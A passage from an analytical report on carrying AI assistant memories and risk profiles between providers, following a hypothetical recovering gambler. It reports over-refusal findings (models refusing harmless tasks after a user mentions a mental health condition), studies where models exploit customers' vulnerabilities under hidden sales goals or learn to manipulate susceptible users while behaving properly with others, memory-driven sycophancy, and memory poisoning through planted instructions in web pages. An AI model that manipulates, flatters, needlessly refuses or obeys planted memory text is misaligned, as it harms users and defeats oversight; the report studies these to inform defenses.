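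Amazon's Bedrock service is a partial exception. The program normally requires people to review automated safety warnings. Bedrock doesn't support that yet, so only customers with a special data storage arrangement can use their approval there. An approval therefore depends not only on who the customer is, but also on a certain level of account security, a certain model and someone watching for misuse. Another provider could reuse the facts about the customer but would have to check the rest itself.

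### Age estimates and age signals

Age is a simpler fact, and providers get it in several ways. ChatGPT's age prediction can override a birth date the user typed in. Adults whose age it gets wrong can correct it with a selfie or an ID through Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI then stops predicting their age.

OpenAI has published no error rate for its age-detection system. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in the teen version, which show that such errors occur but not how often. Even a 2% error rate would wrongly put two million of every hundred million adults in the teen version. Complaints are still weaker evidence of how often the system mistakes teenagers for adults, because a 15-year-old has little reason to report that error.

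App stores are a newer source. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that require the stores to verify users' ages and send an age band to each app, and Alabama followed in 2026. Apps must request and use this signal, according to *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Ruderman's *Texas App Store Age Law is Enjoined* (2025) lists January 2027 as the start date for a California law on operating systems and app stores. That law forbids them to reuse age signals for unrelated purposes, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Use App Store Controls to Keep Online Content From Minors*.

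It is uncertain whether such laws will last. A federal judge blocked Texas's law in December 2025 as a probable violation of free speech, but an appeals court let it take effect in May 2026. The Supreme Court left it in place in July without deciding whether it is constitutional (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). The appeals court heard further arguments in August (Sellers, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, 2026). Outside the United States, Apple has blocked downloads of adult-rated apps in Australia, Brazil and Singapore since February unless it can confirm the user is an adult (MacRumors, *Apple Now Blocks 18+ App Downloads in Australia, Brazil, and Singapore*, 2026).

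An AI app that uses an app store's age signal already bases a safety adaptation on another company's judgment. Claude is for adults only, and its mobile app blocks anyone the store identifies as under 18. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that Anthropic can't correct the store's mistakes. A 19-year-old whose parent once entered the wrong birth year has to ask Apple or Google to fix it, and may need the parent's help. The effect of the mistake also depends on the app, since ChatGPT would give this person a teen version and Claude would give them no access.

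### Accepting another company's check

Separate checks are a nuisance and a privacy risk. Persona handles age checks for OpenAI and identity checks for Anthropic, so a person with both accounts may show the same passport to the same company twice. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic requires a physical document rather than a digital ID and promises not to share the data except with its fraud-prevention partners or where the law requires it. Each extra check creates another copy of the passport, which someone could steal before the company deletes it.

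Reusable proof of age already exists on a small scale. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes how users can share a verified "over 18" statement from an app made by Yoti, an age-checking company. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Any other provider that trusts Yoti could accept the same statement, and it would learn only whether the user is over 18, without seeing the document behind the statement.

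The main objection is that an error would spread. Suppose five providers each check people independently, and each wrongly approves 1% of impostors. An impostor who tries all five has a chance of $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9%, of getting into at least one. With a single shared check, the chance falls to 1%, but success then opens all five. If one restricted model is enough to do serious damage, the shared check is actually safer. (The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. A convincing false identity would probably fool several of them.)

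This advantage disappears if providers accept each other's approvals but keep their own standards. An impostor would then apply to the least careful provider. If that provider wrongly approves 5% of impostors, an impostor has a 5% chance of getting into all five systems, however strict the other four are. Signing the approval wouldn't help, because a signature proves which provider issued it, not how carefully that provider checked.

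If providers share checks, an honest user whom one provider wrongly rejects is locked out everywhere, rather than being able to try another. OpenAI recently found a technical fault in its verification for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. If other companies had relied on those approvals, OpenAI would have had to tell all of them, and each would have had to withdraw access or check the users again.

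A new provider can reasonably accept proof of a fact, such as identity or being over 18, from a checker whose standards it knows and which can tell it about later corrections. But it should decide on permissions itself. OpenAI states in *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* that safeguards should rise with a model's capability. By that principle, a permission for one company's model is a poor basis for access to another company's stronger one.

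### Evidence for more caution and for less

Users can edit the summaries they paste into Claude or Gemini, so any claim in a summary may have been added by the user. How much the new assistant should rely on a claim depends on what would happen if it were false.

Let $p$ be the probability that a note is true, $b$ the benefit of acting on it if it is, and $c$ the cost of acting on it if it isn't. Acting on the note is worthwhile when $p\,b > (1-p)\,c$, which is the same as

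$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

Suppose a note reads "recovering from a gambling addiction", and care with a real addict does nine times as much good as needless care does harm. Then $b = 9$ and $c = 1$, and the assistant should be careful whenever the note is more than 10% likely to be true. If the note instead reads "authorized to test bank security systems", and helping an impostor is 99 times as bad as helping a professional is good, the assistant should help only if the note is more than 99% likely to be true. These numbers are invented, but the second threshold is higher whenever a false permission can do serious harm.

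The two notes also differ in that few people have a reason to invent a gambling addiction, while a person who wants help with an attack has a strong reason to claim to be a professional. The claim therefore does little to distinguish professionals from attackers. If 90 of 100 people who ask for such help are professionals and all 100 have the note, the probability that someone with the note is a professional is still 90%.

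OpenAI treats age roughly this way. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), users who give an age under 18 at sign-up automatically get the teen protections, as do users whose age is in doubt. Users who claim to be adults may have to prove it.

A new assistant should give a missing note even less weight than a false one, and shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user is safe. Colin can delete the line about his gambling addiction before he pastes the summary, and his profile would then look just like that of a man who has never gambled.

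A provider also shouldn't accept every note that seems to call for caution. In Yildirim's experiment, Claude models refused harmless tasks more often after the user mentioned a mental health condition, so an unsupported note should lead to gentler or more careful answers before it leads to refusals. Some notes can also be used to argue for either more caution or less. "Has taken strong painkillers for years" is a reason to warn about drug interactions, but a user could also cite it to get advice on higher doses. The assistant could give the warning without treating the note as a reason to give the dosing advice.

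When the risk is small, the user's word is enough to relax a rule. A nurse who asks for a standard dose listed in any textbook shouldn't need to show identification, because a false claim would do almost no damage. Limits that users set for themselves are harder to handle. Colin banned football odds, and as an adult he is entitled to lift the ban, but he may most want to do so just when he needs it. He could ask his new assistant in advance to wait a few days before acting on any such request. If he has recovered, the delay will do him very little harm.

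## Would portability reduce lock-in, and would that make users safer?

Colin is changing assistants because his employer pays for the new one. Most people have to decide for themselves whether a better assistant is worth starting over with. A switching cost is what a customer spends or loses by changing supplier. For someone changing banks, it is mostly paperwork. For someone changing AI assistants, much of it is the work of teaching the new assistant what they taught the old one, so it grows as they teach the old one more.

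Part of what makes switching providers hard is emotional. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that leaving becomes harder when the AI's memory holds intimate disclosures and coping routines, and that strong portability rights would weaken this effect.

Let $g$ be how much better a rival assistant is per month in the user's eyes, $T$ the number of months she expects to use it, and $s$ the switching cost. She switches only if

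$$g\,T > s$$

Suppose a user thinks a year ahead, and a rival assistant is worth £4 a month more to her than her current one, so she would gain £48 by switching. She would also have to spend six hours explaining her work, family and health again, and she values each hour at £10. She stays with the worse assistant because switching would cost her £60. If importing her information saved her four of those hours, the cost would fall to £20 and she would switch.

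But $g$ includes only the advantages she can see. If the rival is better mainly because it responds more safely in a crisis, she might value its advantage at £1.50 a month, or £18 a year, and decide not to switch even with the import.

### How many people leave

People who pay for AI often leave their provider. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Annual retention ranged from 20% to 45% depending on the provider, lower than for many other subscriptions. Switching rose around major model releases. Customers were very sensitive to price and cared much less about which company they used than about having AI at all. Egan and colleagues take this as a sign of low switching costs.

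Only 2.9% of US consumers were paying one of these companies in April 2026, though, and someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription can keep using the free version. People may install a second app, keep the first and move only their subscription. That could explain why *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, which used app-store data up to December 2025, found little sign that launches took users from rivals.

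Using several assistants is common. About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). In the companion chart, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, the shares for seven individual chatbots add up to 116% of adults, so the average user uses more than two. Much of this use is probably occasional. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a survey of 1,999 American users, found that four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task.

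A person who uses two assistants is less locked in to either, but each knows only some of what the person has shared. If Colin discussed his gambling with one and his budget with the other, the second might help him find a loan without knowing why he needs it. Portability could therefore matter for safety even among people who never switch providers.

None of these studies isolates memory as a reason for staying, and lock-in could well be stronger now than when their data were collected. Egan and colleagues' data end two months before OpenAI launched its redesigned memory. In a late 2025 survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), long-term memory was the second most requested feature, which suggests that many people had little memory to lose at the time.

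Lock-in is probably also much stronger for some people than for others. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which studies teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes users who had become attached to a companion whose memory and behavior the company controlled. Some saved its records themselves or tried to rebuild it elsewhere. The people who confide most in an assistant have the most to lose by leaving, and a risk profile is likely to matter most for them. The average lock-in among people who pay for help with spreadsheets is a poor estimate of theirs.

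Making a transfer easy doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Giovannetti and Siciliani (2020), in *The Impact of Data Portability on Platform Competition*, report that fewer than 5% of bank customers switched even when the transfer took only seven days. Switching rose in car insurance and energy without any data portability, and they attribute the difference largely to contracts that expire and force customers to decide. An AI subscription continues by default, like a bank account, but AI users may be prompted to reconsider when a rival releases a new model.

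### Leaving as a safety measure

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) argues that the freedom to leave is a safety feature. Independent groups now rate assistants. KORA ranks models on child safety, and Tech Against Terrorism tested over 130 models on counter-terrorism, about 60% of which failed. But a rating protects only people who can act on it, and users who switch to a safer assistant have to give up everything their current one has stored about them. If enough customers would leave over a safety failure, the provider also has a reason to fix it, which protects the customers who stay.

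This works only if people leave because of safety, and in the surveys they mostly give other reasons. Zou had respondents choose between imaginary plans that differed in price, advertising, training on users' chats and whether humans review conversations. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices. Protection from harm wasn't among the features, so the experiment can't show how much people would pay for it.

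One of Zou's results complicates the argument that reducing lock-in would make users safer. Respondents valued a plan without human review at $11.20 a month, far more than one without training on their chats ($2.97). For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. Yet human review is one of the steps OpenAI takes when its systems flag an account as dangerous. People who switch assistants for privacy may therefore choose one where nobody follows up on warning signs, and they have the strongest preference for avoiding review in the conversations where those signs are most likely to appear.

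Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people most about AI chatbots. Of 170 answers, 22% were about made-up facts and 15% were about refusals and content filters. None of the ten most common complaints was that an assistant had helped with something dangerous. The closest was excessive agreement with the user, at 3%. The 26 Grok users who rated their reasons for choosing it put its content policy first. These samples are small and come from technology forums, and people in danger may not describe their problem as an overly permissive AI. Still, if refusals annoy customers and lax answers don't, easier switching gives providers a reason to refuse less.

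Some of those refusals are unwarranted, such as the refusals of harmless work in Yildirim's experiment after the assistant was told of a mental health condition. A user who switches providers to avoid them loses no safety. But a user may also want to escape caution that is protecting them. On a bad night, Colin could switch to an assistant that answers questions about betting odds because it has no information about him, even if the new company's general rules are just as strict.

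Portability that the user controls wouldn't prevent this. Colin could transfer his recipes and work projects and leave out his conversations about gambling. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, has built a tool called Selective Memory that would make this easy. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, it searches an exported archive for conversations about subjects such as health and money, so that the user can remove them before the move. Removing them protects privacy, but most safety adaptations are based on those conversations. An automatic transfer would preserve those adaptations, but it would also deny a fresh start to someone whose old assistant had wrongly concluded that they were suicidal.

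The effect on safety therefore depends on why users switch. Someone who switches for a lower price or a better model would have switched anyway, and a portable profile restores their protection sooner. Someone who leaves to escape the caution gets no protection from a profile they can edit, and portability makes leaving slightly easier because everything else moves with them. Egan and colleagues' results on prices and model releases suggest that the first group is much larger. But even a small number of people leaving to escape useful caution could account for a large share of the serious harm, and no study has counted them.

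### How a right to leave can help the incumbent

Portability could also strengthen the company that already has the data. Lam and Liu (2019), in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?*, show how with a model of two periods. In the first period, one company (the incumbent) has the market to itself, and each user decides how much data $q$ to give it. In the second, a rival appears with a basic service that is better by $\delta$. A user who switches can take along a share $\lambda$ of the data, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The incumbent's inferences stay behind. They are worth an extra $v_B$ per unit of data to a user who stays. The user switches if

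$$\delta > (1 - \lambda + v_B)\,q$$

The right-hand side is how much better a rival must be for a user to switch. More portability raises $\lambda$, which shrinks the part in brackets and makes switching easier. But portability also gives users a reason to share more, since their data will keep its value if they leave. Sharing more raises $q$, which increases the value of the inferences they would lose by switching.

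Users share data until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. If giving $q$ units costs the user $\tfrac{1}{2}q^2$ in effort and lost privacy, that point is

$$q = 1 + \lambda\,(1 - F) + (1 + v_B)\,F$$

where $F$ is the chance that the user will stay. A unit of data is worth 1 in the first period. In the second, it is worth $\lambda$ to a user who switches and $1 + v_B$ to one who stays. The table solves the two equations for an invented case in which the rival's improvement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50.

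| Value of the inferences ($v_B$) | Data shared: none portable → all portable | Improvement a rival needs: none portable → all portable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 → 2.00 | 1.02 → 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 → 2.01 | 1.57 → 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.47 → 2.44 | 5.88 → 7.32 |

Portability helps the rival when inferences from the user's data are worth little. When they are worth 3 ($v_B = 3$), the rival has to be about a quarter better than without portability to win the user. Lam and Liu show that the barrier can keep rising with each increase in portability, up to full portability, only if $v_B$ is greater than 2, meaning that a unit of data is worth more through inferences than through direct use in both periods combined. Users in the model still benefit overall, because they anticipate these effects and their data is more useful to them. The danger is that better companies enter the market less often.

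The model fits Article 20 of the GDPR well, since that right probably leaves out inferences such as Colin's payday pattern. It is a weaker fit for chatbot use. In the model, users share more because they can take the data with them later, but few people think about export rights when they confide in an assistant. ChatGPT also saves most of its memories without being asked. Lam and Liu also consider short-sighted users, who ignore the future when they decide what to share. With such users, portability doesn't change $q$ and always helps the rival.

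Inferences are also less tied to one provider than the model assumes. A rival that receives Colin's whole archive may be able to find the payday pattern again. If so, transferring the raw conversations would achieve most of what transferring the inferences would, but with the privacy risks of sharing an archive.

Portability could also leave new users worse off. Companies that expect to lock customers in can afford to give them a lot at the beginning. *Data portability and competition* (Jeon and Menicucci, 2023) finds that portability makes companies compete harder for existing users but offer less to new ones. For AI, that might mean less generous free plans.

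### What happened with phone numbers

Customers once had to give up their phone number to change networks, until regulators in many countries required companies to let them keep it. American toll-free numbers became portable in 1993. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* reports that the phone companies AT&T and MCI then cut their prices, with the largest cuts on large contracts. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* reports that average American mobile prices also fell after portability, by $0.50 a month for plans with the fewest minutes, $3.30 for medium plans and $8.00 for the largest. Heavy users, who presumably had the most to lose from a new number, therefore gained most. In international data, portability lowered mobile prices where the transfer took less than five days, but not where it was slower. Exports from ChatGPT and Meta AI can take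 longer than five days.

Keller, Miller and Wei cite evidence that phone number portability made markets less concentrated but widened the profit gap between the leading company and its competitors.

A phone number used to show which network it belonged to, and therefore what a call would cost. *Mobile Number Portability* (Buehler and Haucap, 2003) points out that once customers could keep their numbers when they switched networks, callers could no longer tell which network they were calling, which let networks charge more for incoming calls. An imported profile could similarly hide safety differences between assistants. If the new assistant greets Colin by name, asks about his sister and avoids mentioning football odds, he may assume that it will be as good as the old one at talking him out of a bet.

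AI memory is a poor match for a phone number in other respects. Notes can lose detail and go out of date, while a number works exactly as before on the new network. Memory is also copied rather than moved, so the old provider may keep everything unless the user deletes it. And a company could use a risk profile to work out when Colin is easiest to sell to, whereas it could learn almost nothing about him from his phone number.

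The effect on prices would probably be smaller as well. Most people use AI for free, and nearly all of those who pay are on plans of $30 a month or less. Providers are more likely to compete for these users on usage limits, advertising and model quality. Whether they would also compete on safety depends on whether customers notice it.

### Who pays for a risk profile?

Building a good risk profile costs money. OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, required clinical advice and a specially trained model. If a rival can import the profile for free, a company may decide not to build one.

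Suppose better risk detection costs £3 per user, and users who feel well looked after stay longer and bring in an extra £4, so the investment is profitable. If a rival can offer the same care after importing a user's safety adaptations, fewer users have that reason to stay. If the extra revenue falls to £2, the company won't invest, and users of both assistants are worse off. (Jin and Vasserman have studied the same problem with car insurers' records of how people drive.) Judging by Lam and Liu's model, the company might instead invest relatively more in inferences that users can't transfer and less in the basic service. It might then become better at detecting danger and less willing to share what it found.

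In *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, Riley (2025) considers AI data fairly open today but reports concern that commercial incentives will push companies to lock it up. The principles in the Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* call for transfers "on a reciprocal basis". Reciprocity would stop a company from importing profiles while refusing to export its own, but every company could still invest a little less and wait for the others.

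The worry about under­investment probably overstates what a provider would lose.

A rival that imports OpenAI's notes doesn't get the training that taught OpenAI's model to use them. OpenAI may also have little revenue to lose from portability, since users showed no preference for everyday answers written with its safety summaries. If customers don't notice a risk profile, few of them stay because of it, so making it portable would do little to reduce a provider's financial incentive to build one.

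The incentive then has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidates are safety duties and liability. Suppose the law makes a provider pay $L$ when it carelessly contributes to serious harm, and better detection reduces the chance of such harm by $\Delta p$ per user at a cost of $k$. The provider should invest if

$$\Delta p\,L > k$$

If detection prevents 3 cases per 100,000 users and each case would cost the provider £200,000, detection saves £6 per user, which justifies spending £3 per user on it. This calculation doesn't change if a rival can copy the resulting safety adaptations for free, because the provider is still responsible for its own users. A regulator could get a similar result by requiring every provider to look for signs of serious risk.

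Liability also has weaknesses. Harmed users have to prove that the assistant contributed to the harm, which is difficult when they were already ill or in debt. Liability also gives the old provider no financial reason to prepare a good export for a departing customer, so the law would have to require that separately.

A badly designed rule could discourage companies from importing users' risk profiles. A company that recommends a casino after reading that a user is "at high risk of relapse" is easier to blame than one that never knew about the risk, so its lawyers might advise it to accept Colin's recipes but reject his risk profile. A duty to take reasonable care to learn about such risks, including by reading what a user chooses to bring, would remove the advantage of not knowing.

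## How could a portable profile be used against the user?

Someone could take advantage of Colin using the same notes that would help a new assistant protect him. A betting company could time its offers to his payday, and a person who wanted to hurt him could learn what he is ashamed of. His old provider already has this information, so most of these dangers exist before any transfer. Moving the notes puts a copy under another company's rules and often leaves a file on the user's devices.

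### Arguments tailored to the person

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

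When GPT-4 had the six facts about a participant, the odds that the participant came to agree more with its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no personal data. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

The 81.2% figure combines two effects, because it compares an AI that had personal data with a human who had none. The effect of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it, which the article originally reported as statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in September, in *Author Correction*, after finding a calculation error. The estimated effect is a 48.7% increase in the odds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of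 127.6%. With 150 debates per condition, the experiment was too small to show whether the data had a large effect or none.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had far more participants. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. To personalize the models, the researchers gave them the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained them further on personalized conversations, or used a second model with information about the person to pick the most persuasive of several replies. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

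Other methods had much larger effects. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The two studies' results may be compatible, since the corrected interval from the debates is wide enough to include a small effect. If they do conflict, the difference in format could be the reason. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it helped to know which argument would suit the listener. In the larger study, one model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, enough that some will suit almost anyone.

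Both studies were about public issues, on which many people already have firm views. An assistant more often gives advice on decisions the user hasn't made yet. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank the shares of three drug companies as investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied the same evidence to their own lives, using their age, job, income, household and values. Of these, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The participants who got tailored arguments noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or its advice as better. Matching the AI's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

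*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found the opposite in a study of 407 people. Participants decided on the budget for a fictional city's flood barrier, and an assistant argued against the experts' recommendation. The assistant was most persuasive when it used a neutral tone and didn't mention the participant's background. In every version, most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The results probably differ because the personal details were relevant to the decision only in the first study. A person's income and household affect how they should invest, but an explanation built around their hobby adds nothing to the case against a flood barrier.

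Both experiments were limited to a single conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One group's AI had a profile from a long survey, similar to an imported one, and another's had summaries of the earlier sessions. Neither kind of personalization made people feel closer to the AI or accept impossible suggestions more often. But when the AI remembered earlier sessions, the amount people revealed about themselves grew faster from day to day. If this also happens outside the laboratory, the profile a user could one day export will become more intimate over time.

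Personal data seems to make an AI somewhat more persuasive when the data is relevant to the decision, and to make little difference otherwise. A single provider can already use it this way. Portability slightly increases the danger, because a new assistant could tailor its arguments to the user from the first day.

### A list of weaknesses

Knowing that a user "hates himself after a loss and hides it from his family" is much more useful to a manipulator than knowing that he is 44 and works in an office. No study has tested on real people whether a list of vulnerabilities makes an AI more persuasive than demographic data does, partly because such an experiment could hurt its participants.

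In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants chose between one good option and three harmful ones, with advice from GPT-4o. The study excluded people with mental or physical health conditions. Some advisers had a hidden goal of steering participants to a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with a close friend, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with such an adviser and 12.8% with a neutral one. They rated the two as about equally helpful. Every adviser, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality scores, so the experiment shows the effect of the hidden goal and not of the profile.

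In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether models will exploit a customer's weakness when a business gives them a reason to. They tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. In one, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and used the customer's money trouble as the reason.

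A pushy assistant might push everyone equally, so the researchers compared each message with a copy in which the customer had no such problem. Their measure of targeting is

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

where $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept what the company wants. If $\tau$ is positive, the sales goal makes the model exploit the vulnerable customer's situation more than it exploits the other customer's.

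Across nine open models, $\tau$ was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 for distressed ones. For the newest Gemini model tested, it was about 20 points for both. Twelve of the 15 models targeted one or both groups. But GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the company's choice, and GPT-5.4-mini promoted it less often to customers short of money than to those who weren't. Developers can therefore prevent or at least greatly reduce this behavior.

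The assistants in this study had only one sentence about each customer's problem, which the customer had volunteered. A risk profile would contain far more, including things Colin would never tell an airline. However, Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether it would have worked. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how much it changes people's beliefs or behavior (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*).

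A model can also learn to single out vulnerable people without any instruction from a business. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained to get good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A test that averages over all users could easily miss this. A portable profile would presumably make vulnerable users easier to identify.

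It is unclear how long such a list stays useful. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) concludes that susceptibility depends on framing and context and isn't necessarily a fixed trait. That makes a bare label such as "vulnerable" less useful than the payday pattern, which shows when Colin is susceptible and to what.

The persuasion experiments also leave out the most obvious use of a list, which is finding people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 adults are recovering gamblers, one in ten of them would respond to a casino's offer, and nobody else would. At 10p per advertisement, advertising to everybody costs £1,000 and brings in ten gamblers at £100 each. Advertising only to the 100 people on a list costs £10 and brings in the same ten at £1 each, so the list makes exploiting them a hundred times cheaper without making the advertisement any more persuasive.

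Colin's old provider could already do all this with its own notes. Portability makes it easier for others, because a user can hand the whole list to a company they know almost nothing about. Someone could offer a free assistant mainly to collect the profiles people import into it.

### Flattery

Models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* measured how much more often this happens when the model has information from a user's past. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports these increases in agreement:

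| Model | With past conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 33% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 4% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25% | No significant change |

GPT 5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, didn't become more agreeable. Some of the effect didn't depend on who the user was, since artificial conversations also made three of the models agree more.

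*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also finds that models with a memory system are more sycophantic than models that read the plain chat history, in tests of five models and three memory systems. Much of the increase arises when the system extracts memories from the conversation. A likely reason is that a summary keeps the user's opinion and drops the objections to it. If Colin once argued that he had a method for picking winners, the note might read "has a method for picking winners", without the assistant's explanation of why the method loses money.

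*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of memory that lead to flattery: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. Its questions are factual and don't ask for the user's point of view, yet models still repeat the bias in the memories. A note that Colin once worked in a betting shop could make an assistant defer to him on odds, even though that is the subject on which he most needs independent answers.

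The tendency to flatter belongs to the model that reads the notes, so an import can't carry it over directly. But an import gives the new assistant Colin's opinions before he states them there, so flattery can start sooner. The pasted summaries that Claude and Gemini accept are also the compressed kind of context that did worst in most of these tests. The severity depends on the new provider, as the same profile could make one assistant much more agreeable and leave another unchanged. No experiment has measured flattery before and after a real transfer.

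### Training and advertising

When a user gives a note to a new provider, the new provider's terms apply to that copy instead of the old provider's promises.

The first thing to check is whether a provider trains its models on imported data. Google's policy has allowed training on imported chats, though users can now reportedly opt out. Since autumn 2025, Anthropic has asked consumers whether it may train on their chats. If a company trains on an imported conversation, deleting the conversation later doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

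The policies on advertising differ more. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads it shows them, although it initially left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for ads. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. It promised not to sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and to keep ads away from subjects such as mental health. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads.

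A rule about sensitive subjects protects Colin only if the system recognizes the subject. The rule might cover his addiction, which is a health condition, but miss the £6,000 he owes his sister, which looks like an ordinary debt. An ad for a quick loan could comply with all of these policies and still be dangerous for him. Rahman and colleagues point out that ChatGPT has offered users "financial memories" and links to their bank accounts since June 2026. Future profiles could therefore contain much more of this kind of information.

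The law adds some protection. A provider needs Colin's explicit consent to use his health data, and that consent would have to cover advertising too. The EU's AI Act also restricts AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Akbulut and colleagues note that this applies only if the AI causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act doesn't apply in Britain.

Portability creates one new problem here, because a user can share something with a company that shows no ads and later import it into an assistant that does. Few people will compare the two companies' policies before they click "import". Even a strict policy may not last. Data can also end up with companies the person never dealt with, as happened when carmakers sold records of people's driving. But a transfer can also reduce the danger, as when someone moves from an assistant with ads to one without them and deletes the old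 account.

### Planted memories

Outsiders can also add to a profile. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies have tried to make assistants remember them as sources to recommend. Its researchers found more than 50 texts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions*. Some were hidden behind buttons that offer to summarize a web page. These counts don't show how many attempts succeeded or how many users followed the resulting advice.

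A planted memory can affect later conversations unrelated to the page it came from. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* mentions health, finance and security as areas where this could distort recommendations. Microsoft explains elsewhere that an attacker without access to memory has to succeed in a single exchange. With memory, the text can stay stored until the user asks a relevant question, and by then nobody connects it to its source.

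An export would probably include the planted text. Anthropic requests stored instructions word for word in its import prompt, so a planted instruction would look like one of Colin's own. The old provider may have a log of the web page it came from, but the new one receives only the text. A digital signature doesn't help, because the planted entry was there before the provider signed the file, and the signature might make the entry look more reliable. If the old provider finds and deletes the entry a month later, the new assistant still has a copy.

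Importing also gives other people a way to influence how an assistant treats the user, because the import box accepts any text the user pastes, including a profile that someone else has altered. In Colin's case, that person might be a friend who wants him back at the racecourse. The danger is greater for a woman with a violent partner. If he could edit her profile before she imported it, he could remove her account of the violence or add a line saying that she tends to exaggerate. An assistant that relied on that line might then talk her out of leaving.

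Microsoft has added filters and memory controls to its Copilot assistant and advises users to check their stored memories, according to Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant* (2026). Users who check are more likely to catch an obviously out-of-place entry than one like "prefers this bank", which they might take for something they once said and which ChatGPT's summary page may not show. Google's request for a dated quotation with each entry helps, since there should be no quotation for a preference the user never expressed.

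The new provider can do more than the user to guard against planted entries. It can label imported entries and treat them as claims about the user instead of instructions. It can also ask for confirmation before acting on any entry that favors a particular company or makes the assistant less careful. Without such measures, a sentence planted in one assistant carries over to every assistant the person uses later.

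### People who get hold of the file

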